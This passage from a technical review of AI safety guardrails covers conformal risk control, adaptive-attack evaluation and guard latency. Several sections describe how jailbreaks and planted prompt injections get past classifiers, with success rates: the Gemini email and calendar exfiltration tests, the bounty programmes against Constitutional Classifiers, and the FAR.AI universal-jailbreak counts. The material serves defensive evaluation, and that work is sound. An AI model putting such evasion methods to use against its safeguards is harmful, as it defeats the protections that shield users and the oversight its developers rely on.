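Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the budget runs out, the answer receives an infinite penalty. If a way of choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, it must have zero probability of producing an answer that exceeds the budget, because any positive probability would make the expected penalty infinite.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to an ideal method of choosing tokens, and only if such a method with a finite penalty exists. The working system uses a large penalty instead of an infinite one and searches a limited number of continuations. If it finds none within the budget after two attempts, it continues anyway. The derivation also assumes that costs are never negative, but the reported average costs are negative for both guarded models, so the cost model's scores would need some adjustment to fit the theory.

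| Guarded model | Answers within budget, unguarded | Answers within budget, InferenceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.5% | 91.0% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.9% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but about 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget, so "almost surely safe" doesn't describe the working system. Beaver's 100% means the test found no violations, which is weaker than a proof.

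The same cost model steered and scored the answers. If it misses some kind of harm, InferenceGuard won't avoid that harm and the test won't count it. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

A developer could enforce the budget by having the system refuse whenever the best available answer's score exceeds it. No answer scored over the budget would then reach the user, but answers that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless still would.

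### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control assumes that a learned component will make errors, and chooses a threshold that limits how many. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It needs a calibration set of labelled items that the developer hasn't used for training.

To limit a classifier's miss rate, the developer runs it on n harmful calibration items and picks the highest threshold at which

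(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target miss rate. With 999 items and a target of 1%, the threshold can allow nine misses, because (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 1%.

The extra 1 accounts for the next harmful item. At this threshold, the classifier misses the next item only if its score is among the ten lowest of all 1,000. If the next item and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. This reasoning works for any classifier, but a poor one has to block more harmless items to meet the target.

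The formula also shows why the method can't guarantee zero misses. Even if the classifier catches every calibration item, the left-hand side is still 1/(n + 1), which is also the expected miss rate when the threshold is set at the hardest item in a zero-failure test. If the target is too low for the size of the calibration set, the method defaults to the most cautious setting, which for a classifier means blocking everything.

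The guarantee covers the average miss rate over many possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can miss more. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks growths in medical images, with a target of missing 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%. With 999 calibration examples and a 1% target, the average guarantee allows nine misses, but a developer who wants 95% confidence that one particular threshold meets the target can allow only four.

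Angelopoulos and colleagues also require that a more cautious setting never increases the error. Misses meet this condition, since lowering a threshold can't create new ones, but other measures, such as precision, may not meet it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the method can still approximately control the error for such measures if the calibration set is large enough.

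### Applications to guard models and agents

A developer can't adjust a threshold if the guard returns only "block" or "allow", as many hosted language models do. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* adjusts the guard's written instructions instead, using a related method that gives a stated level of confidence. In the simpler of its two versions, a program writes a pool of candidate instructions and tests each on attacks it didn't use to write them. It then calculates an upper bound on each candidate's miss rate, discards the candidates whose bound exceeds the target, and keeps the remaining candidate that allows the largest number of harmless requests.

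The method divides the allowed risk of error by the number of candidates, as with several harm categories. With 20 candidates, a 1% target and 95% confidence, a candidate with no misses must be tested on 597 attacks to qualify, about twice as many as if it were the only candidate. If no candidate qualifies, the method selects none. In experiments on four datasets that covered planted instructions and leaks of confidential information, the selected guards consistently met their targets on new test items.

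Guarantees differ in which error they limit. *ConformalGuard* (2026), tested on phishing and ordinary emails, guarantees a limit on false positives but not misses. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A learned model scores each proposed tap or typed entry, and the agent carries out only those with scores below a threshold. The guarantee limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out.

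That share can be low even if the safety layer does nothing. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, an agent that carries out every proposed action meets a 1% limit with a miss rate of 100%. Feng and colleagues also say a 1% limit means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula includes the actions the agent holds back in the total. If the agent holds back half of all actions, up to 2% of those it carries out could be harmful. Calibrating on harmful actions alone would limit the miss rate directly.

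### Why attackers break the assumption

Conformal guarantees depend on future items resembling the calibration items. Ordinary users may change their behaviour slowly, but attackers look for inputs the classifier misses and keep using them.

A change in attacks can loosen the bound considerably. Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new attacks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the expected miss rate on attacks like the old ones is at most α, the expected rate on the new ones can be as high as α + d. With α = 1% and d = 0.2, the limit rises to 21%. If attackers switch completely to methods absent from the calibration set, d is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the miss rate.

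Developers can correct for some changes by giving more weight to the calibration items that have become more common. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps, using counts of how often each app appears in the calibration data and in use. This correction can't account for attacks that don't exist yet, because nobody can count them.

Developers can also calibrate against the worst change in a list fixed in advance, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. For example, a developer could rewrite each harmful request in 20 specified ways and count a miss if any version gets through. The resulting threshold would protect against attackers who choose the best of those 20 rewrites, but not against those who invent another.

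*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method whose guarantee covers any mixture of several known sources. This would help if attackers began to use one known attack method much more often, but the guarantee would still not cover a completely new one.

### Combining rules and classifiers

Hard rules work best for actions with a fixed structure, such as payments, file deletions and medication orders. An attacker may persuade a language model that a dose of 5,000 mg is safe, but a rule that enforces a 1,000 mg limit will still block it. Rules also take little compute and are easy to audit.

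Fixed rules work badly when harm depends on what an action means in context. Feng and colleagues argue that such rules are brittle on phone screens, which change constantly and differ between apps. A tap on a "Transfer" button may be what the user wanted or the result of a malicious message on the screen. A rule that stopped every payment would prevent the harm but make the agent useless for shopping. A classifier can compare the action with the user's request, but it will make some errors.

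The hospital could combine coded rules with a classifier. The AI system would submit orders only through a form with fixed fields, and software would reject any order with a missing field or unit. The rules would then check the single dose and the daily total. The classifier would read the orders that passed, along with the patient's notes, and would also check every chat message. It could block an order that the rules allowed but could not override a rejection.

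In the earlier example, the extended rules would catch 92 of the 100 harmful drafts, assuming complete and correct records. If the classifier caught six of the other eight, all dangerous chat messages, the combined miss rate would be 2%. The evaluator would need to measure the classifier on that kind of message, because its recall on ordinary overdose orders could be very different. False positives also add up, so if the rules block 0.2% of harmless items and the classifier blocks 0.5%, the combination could block up to 0.7%.

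Rules can also limit the damage when a learned component fails. *ConfGuard* (2026) checks a model's predictions about industrial equipment against bounds based on physics. Someone who tampers with the sensor data can avoid detection only if they shift the prediction by no more than the gap between it and the bound, plus the alarm threshold. A daily dose limit would work similarly in the hospital. A harmful order that the classifier missed could still get through, but it couldn't take the recorded total above the limit.

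## How well does a classifier hold against attackers who adapt to it?

Attackers who can study a classifier and change their methods usually do much better than a fixed test suggests. A fixed test set only measures how well the classifier blocks attacks that someone had already written. If it blocks 98% of them, an attacker who finds the 2% that work can use only those and succeed nearly every time.

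No useful safety layer is likely to stop every attacker forever. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt, and finding it could take minutes or years. In practice, Vassilev aims to make the search take more resources than attackers have, so evaluators need to measure how much effort a successful attack takes.

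### Fixed and adaptive tests

Researchers studying image classifiers learned between 2018 and 2020 that fixed tests can be misleading. Many defences stopped existing methods of altering a picture to fool a classifier, but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Some had only made working attacks harder to find with the usual search methods, and left the classifier as easy to fool as before.

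*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites this history to explain why Google tests its Gemini models with adaptive attacks. The researchers gave Gemini access to a user's email or calendar and planted instructions in a message or event to see whether the model would send the user's private data to an attacker. They tested the model without the extra guardrails that Google adds in its products.

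The researchers tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 against three automated attack methods. They first used each method to develop attacks on the undefended model, then used it to develop new attacks with each defence in place. The new, adaptive attacks did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method. In the other eight, the original attacks did better, perhaps because the defence gave the attack method confusing feedback without making the model much safer. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack and report whichever succeeds more often.

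For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model itself to resist planted instructions. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, with attacks developed on Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then let the three methods, called A, B and C here, adapt to the new model:

| Task | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
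| Email | B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | C | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but an attacker would choose the best method. That method's success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. Google's training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain the difference.

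The 18% figure is an average over many attacks and five tools, while the 94.6% figure is for the best attack in one scenario, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, anyone who saw only the fixed test would have expected a much larger improvement on the calendar task.

Some defences hold up against attackers who adapt. When the researchers also warned Gemini 2.5 in the prompt not to reveal private information, method A's success rate on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, such a warning could hinder users who want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

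*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models and found a similar gap. For each defence, the paper compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Across both models, the average increase was 15.8 percentage points.

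Part of that gap may come from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks covered only 40, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same cases helps to correct for this. These are the average success rates over all the attacks of each kind:

| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
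|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

PIGuard is a classifier that screens the text an agent retrieves. It stopped nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked on Qwen3-4B, but attacks adapted to it succeeded about as often as attacks on the undefended model.

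RETA, the researchers' own method, trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. It did far better, but 40 cases are too few to be sure how much better. The most successful adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B with RETA worked in three of the 40 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The adaptive attacks may also have been fairly weak, since they worked only 32% of the time on an undefended model, even though the cases were chosen for being vulnerable.

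*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) showed that adaptive attacks can defeat jailbreak defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks.

### What the attacker knows and can do

A result against adaptive attackers is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what resources the attackers had, mainly their knowledge, access, number of attempts and time.

An attacker's knowledge can include the classifier's policy, design and training data. He et al. assume that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. This is a sensible default because designs leak, and a safety layer that depends on secrecy could then fail suddenly.

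An attacker's access is what they can send and what they can see in return. A black-box attacker sees only the final output. A grey-box attacker also sees some internal information, such as the model's probabilities, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights. A service that uses an open guard model such as Llama Guard should assume white-box access. The attacker can then test attacks on their own computer, where the service can't see the failed attempts.

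The number of attempts matters because some attacks take many queries to develop. On Gemini 2.0, the attacks in the table above took between 540 and about 125,000 queries to reach their best results. An evaluator who stopped after 1,000 queries would have missed most of those results. Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful attack on the undefended model cost less than $10 to develop, so running many queries isn't necessarily expensive.

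Evaluators should report both how long the attackers worked and how skilled they were, since an expert may achieve in an hour what takes a beginner many hours. It also helps to say whether the attackers could use automated tools, which let one person make far more attempts in the same time.

### How attempts add up

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

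| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 10% of the time, and the other nine have no chance. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but only about 10% of attackers will succeed within 100 attempts.

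The formula underestimates an attacker's chance of success when attackers learn from their failures. If an attacker has a 1% chance on each of the first 50 attempts and a 3% chance on each of the next 50, their chance of succeeding at least once is 87%. Attackers can also share what they learn, so a method that took one person weeks to find may work for someone else on the first try.

A service can limit an attacker's attempts by banning accounts. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that red-teaming research should consider the whole deployed system, partly because the system can detect and ban malicious users. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of triggering a ban. The chance of success before a ban is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9%. But someone with ten accounts would have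 about a 62% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the government institute tested the safeguards of 22 models with 1.8 million attempts, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable. If each harmful behaviour came from one attempt, the average success rate was about 3.4%, and 20 independent attempts at that rate would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. The average mixes strong and weak models, so it can't be used to predict the result for any one of them.

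### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers

To test the 2025 prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. They estimate that 183 people actively took part, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

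The participants received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. A report counted as a universal jailbreak only if it answered all ten questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

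None of the 113 reports met this standard. One had seemed to meet it, but it depended on the software fault described earlier. When the researchers combined each participant's reports and required full detail, the best participant had answers to six of the ten questions.

Only four reports included a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A test with ten easier questions might have produced a universal jailbreak, so the choice of questions matters as much as the number of participants.

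The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs and a survey of participants. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they describe it as over 3,000 hours. They acknowledge that self-reported hours may make the estimate too high. The mean is about 26 hours per active participant, and the total payout of $95,000 is about $20 an hour, so the result may not apply to attackers with much more time or money.

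If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would give a 95% upper bound of about one per 1,600 hours of similar work. The prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for real use, so the result doesn't show how well a practical version would have resisted jailbreaks.

People broke the system in a later public challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams got through all eight levels and earned $55,000 in total. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic later wrote that participants in its bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, probably referring to this challenge. The claims of "none" and "one" are compatible because they describe different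 tests.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had previously produced only one fully successful attack on them. The only feedback the method needs is whether the system blocked each input. Estimates based on hours of human red-teaming may therefore be a poor guide to how long a safety layer will last against automated attackers.

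### Comparing vulnerability rates

Cunningham and colleagues ran red-teaming programmes on four systems, including the final version of the second generation. They again counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that worked on more than five of eight questions. The amount of testing differed between systems, so the researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. The intervals below are calculated from their counts:

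| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of vulnerabilities is λ, the probability of finding exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The upper limit is the λ at which the chance of finding k or fewer is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the λ at which the chance of finding k or more is 2.5%. For two vulnerabilities, the limits are 0.24 and 7.22. Dividing these by 226,000 queries gives 1 to 32 vulnerabilities per million queries.

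The first two intervals overlap almost completely. Cunningham and colleagues report that the older pair had 2.2 times as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the exchange classifier, although their counts give 2.1. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier's rate could be anywhere from twice the older pair's to one-nineteenth of it. Even if the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The researchers would have needed roughly two million queries against each system for an 80% chance of detecting a true 2.1-fold difference.

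The final system had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were as vulnerable as the older pair, it would still have about a 15% chance of a result this good. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the older pair, a difference at least this large would occur only about 4% or 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, but it doesn't show which is best.

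The programmes also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for. The systems guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, the researchers raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced half of the questions, and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. These changes probably helped attackers, so their rates may make the newer systems look worse than they are. But the researchers also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

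Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the programme for other purposes. A classifier that refuses less could therefore have fewer queries counted, which would raise its vulnerability rate. Several vulnerabilities may also come from one person or one idea, in which case the Poisson intervals are too narrow.

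Against the older pair, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. By the participants' own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find, in a programme with an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

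Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery for one system took 30 hours, the longest of any system. That comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The two-stage system shows why a bounty programme may not be enough of a test. No participant found a jailbreak that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result from experts for the final system, so its single vulnerability doesn't show how well it would resist the same experts.

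### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack is evidence that a safety layer is strong only if the attack would probably have succeeded on a weaker one. Kaur expresses this with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming effort succeeds against a vulnerable system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If the effort fails, the odds that the system is safe are multiplied by

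(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁).

If attackers have a q₁ = 0.9 chance of breaking an unsafe system and a q₀ = 0.1 chance of breaking a safe one, one failed effort multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 9. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a miss to change the odds as much. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, a failed effort multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because the attackers would usually have broken a safe system too. A failed effort by weak attackers, with q₁ = 0.02 and q₀ = 0.01, hardly changes the odds.

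Kaur uses the term "discrimination" for the difference in evidence between such efforts. A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee discrimination, because attackers who break every system can't tell a safe one from a vulnerable one.

Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, which is a system known to be vulnerable that the same attackers also try to break. Sharma and colleagues made a partial check of this kind when they reran a sample of their red-teamers' prompts, as described earlier. The full results include two intermediate versions of the system:

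| System | Prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The fall from 14% to 0.5% is evidence that the classifiers work, because it comes from prompts that succeeded without them. But the red-teamers would probably have written more direct prompts for an unguarded model. A better control would give new participants a weaker system and the same amount of time.

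Evaluators should also avoid counting every prompt as a separate trial, which would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the results of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Kaur counts a second trial only if someone starts again without using what the first person learned.

A recent independent test had a clear positive control. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and tried the resulting attacks on four leading models. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results from July:

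| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros are informative because the same attacks worked on the other models. If random attacks worked on a model 1.8% of the time, as they did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is about one in 80 million. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore almost certainly stronger against this kind of attack.

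The result doesn't show how the models would do against new methods. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%, but that bound applies only to attacks assembled in the same way from the same public techniques. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on each of the two stronger models without finding a universal jailbreak, compared with about $58 per jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one with this search method would therefore cost at least $14,200, but a more skilled attacker might find a cheaper way.

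### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A system with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the US government's directive in June as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic continued to say that nobody had found a universal one for Claude Mythos, which the directive covered along with Claude Fable 5. A narrow jailbreak may still be enough for an attacker who needs the answer to only one question.

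The result also depends on who or what judges the answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated methods of judging jailbreaks and finds large differences in how well they agree with human judgments, even when they use the same model.

Counting jailbreaks gives the same weight to a trick that reveals one minor fact as to a method that removes nearly every safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A method that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 for added capability, even if it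 works every time. That baseline will shift as tools improve, so evaluators will need to date their ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

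## How much delay and computation does a safety layer add?

The delay a safety layer adds depends mainly on when its checks run and whether users have to wait for them. The same check can more than double the wait for an answer or add nothing.

### Checks on the request

Suppose a model with no safety layer takes 500 ms to show the first piece of its answer (its time to first token). If an input check runs in series, the model starts only after the check finishes, so the user waits 500 ms plus the time the check takes. If the check runs in parallel, the model starts immediately and the software holds back the first token until the check finishes, so the user waits for whichever takes longer.

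| Time for the check | First token, in series | First token, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 57 ms | 557 ms (11% longer) | 500 ms (no change) |
| 792 ms | 1,292 ms (158% longer) | 792 ms (58% longer) |

The slower check adds 292 ms even in parallel, because it outlasts the model's own start.

Running the check in parallel with the model wastes some computation, because the model begins to answer requests that the check then blocks. The waste is small if the layer blocks one request in a thousand. Sharing hardware can be a bigger problem. If the check slows the model's start by 10%, the first token arrives after 550 ms instead of 500 ms, however quickly the check finishes.

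The percentages also depend on the model's speed. In tests of a monitor for streamed answers, *ADTGuard* (2026) reports a time to first token of about 104 ms for the unguarded model. With that model, the 57 ms check would add 55% to that time if run in series, and the 792 ms check would add 688 ms even if run in parallel.

### Checks on the answer

An output check can't start until there is some text to read. The software can hold text back until the check has finished, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately, which lets some harmful text appear before the check blocks the response.

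*SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks answers sentence by sentence and gives formulas for the delay. Its average test answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check takes 36 ms. The table applies these figures to a model that writes 50 tokens per second, with times counted from when it starts writing:

| Method | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 ms | 3,200 ms |
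| Check the whole answer at the end | 3,236 ms | 3,236 ms |
| Pause the model to check each sentence | 236 ms | 3,776 ms |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | 236 ms | 3,236 ms |
| Show text immediately and check in the background | 20 ms | 3,200 ms |

Checking at the end adds only 36 ms to the total, but the user sees a blank screen for more than three seconds. An evaluator who measured only the total time would miss this wait.

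Checking each sentence while the model writes the next works well if the check is faster than the writing. If an answer has M sentences, each check takes D and the model takes c to write a sentence, the added delay is

(M − 1) × max(0, D − c) + D.

Here c is 200 ms, so only the last check adds delay. If the model wrote 500 tokens per second, c would be 20 ms and the added delay would be 15 × 16 + 36 = 276 ms, for an answer that takes only 320 ms to write. The formula uses the average time per check, so it doesn't account for occasional slow ones. A single check that took 500 ms would delay the text by about 300 ms at the original speed.

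With background checking, the user may read a whole harmful sentence, plus a couple of tokens of the next, before the software stops the answer. That may be tolerable for insults, but one sentence can reveal a dangerous detail.

Checking every token exposes less text but gives the guard less time for each check. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's time per check by the model's time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token is due, so the software can block that token without slowing the answer. If the ratio is above 1 and the software holds tokens back, the text appears only as fast as the guard can check it.

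The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) takes 22.2 ms per token when checking one answer on an otherwise idle Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). It takes 23.7 ms when checking 64 answers at once. If the guarded model writes a token every 20 ms, the guard takes about 1.2 times as long per token as the model when checking 64 answers, so a 1,000-token answer takes nearly 24 seconds instead of 20. The guard would not slow a model that takes 30 ms per token.

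The same paper also reports 0.37 ms per token per answer, which is 23.7 ms divided by 64. This figure is useful for working out how many GPUs a service needs, but each user still waits 23.7 ms for the verdict on a token.

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested checks tokens in batches as the model writes them. Larger batches mean fewer checks, but the software has to either withhold more text from the user or show more of it before each check.

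Guards built into the model can cause delay too, even when they need very little computation, so counting arithmetic operations can miss the problem. *PGuard* (2026) finds that most of its guard's overhead arises while the model reads the prompt. The model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, but a simple version of the guard updates its running score one token at a time, so the GPU must start many tiny operations in sequence. *PGuard* reduces the delay by computing these updates in parallel.

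### How to measure delay

The most direct method is to send the same requests with the safety layer on and off, and compare the times for each pair. In *ADTGuard*, the researchers also kept the model's answer identical within each pair, so that differences in length couldn't affect the result. These are the times for prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 1,024:

| | Monitor off | Monitor on | Increase |
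|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 103.5 ms | 127.2 ms | 23% |
| Time per later token | 18.8 ms | 21.1 ms | 12% |
| Total time | 19.3 s | 21.7 s | 12% |

The monitor added about 2.33 ms per token, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.32 to 2.34 ms. The interval covers only the variation between runs on the same equipment, and other hardware could give a very different result.

If the layer changes the prompt or sends some requests to another model, the evaluator can't keep the answers identical and needs to test enough requests for random differences in answer length to average out.

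The test requests should be as long as real ones, because a guard takes longer to process a long document than a short question. The guard's own instructions also add time. *Protect* (2025) compares several guards on the same H100 and attributes most of the differences in their times to the lengths of their prompt templates.

In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), the guard's fixed instructions make up about 93% of the tokens it reads. A server can store the results of processing these instructions and reuse them for the next request, so it only has to process the remaining 7% or so. A test that sends thousands of requests in a row will nearly always benefit from this, but the first request after a restart won't. Evaluators should report whether the stored results were available.

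Load matters even more. Suppose a guard handles one request at a time, each taking exactly 57 ms, and requests arrive at random. If the guard is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait in the queue is

57 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) ms.

| Share of time the guard is busy | Average wait in the queue | Average wait plus check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 ms | 86 ms |
| 80% | 114 ms | 171 ms |
| 95% | 542 ms | 599 ms |

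Real servers process several requests together, so their figures will differ, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity. A test that waits for each reply before sending the next request can't create a queue, so it will underestimate the delay on a busy service. The evaluator should match the rate and bursts of requests expected in real use, and should report the hardware and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together).

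Published times often leave out part of the delay. The times in *Persona Guardrail* cover only the guard model's processing on one accelerator, not the network or the surrounding application. If the guard runs on another server and the round trip takes 40 ms, a 57 ms check takes 97 ms in total. Measuring from the user's side of the connection includes the network and application delays as well as the model's processing time.

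### Why averages are not enough

Suppose 98% of a guard's checks take 40 ms and 2% take 1,000 ms. The mean is about 59 ms, almost the same as for a guard that always takes 59 ms, but the percentiles differ. The first guard's median (p50) and 95th percentile (p95) are both 40 ms, while its 99th percentile (p99) is 1,000 ms. An evaluator should run the same requests with the layer on and off, then report all three percentiles for the whole service in each run and for the delay added to each request. Subtracting one run's p99 from the other's doesn't give the p99 of the added delay, because different requests may be slow in each run.

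Estimating a high latency percentile takes many requests. By definition, one request in 1,000 is slower than the true p99.9. A test of n independent requests has a 1 − 0.999^n chance of including at least one of these slow requests. That chance is 63% with 1,000 requests and reaches 95% at 2,995. The calculation is the same as for a test with zero misses.

Even 2,995 requests don't give a precise estimate of the p99.9, since on average only three of them will be slower than it. An evaluator who wants about 100 such requests needs to send 100,000. Slow requests also tend to cluster, for example when a server is overloaded, so a test should run at different times of day.

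*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark for AI hardware in cars whose delay percentile depends on the task. It uses p99.9 for driving tasks such as detecting objects, where a late result could cause a crash, but only p90 for a language model that answers questions on the dashboard. The researchers chose p99.9 because it captures irregular delays and still lets companies finish a test in about a day instead of weeks.

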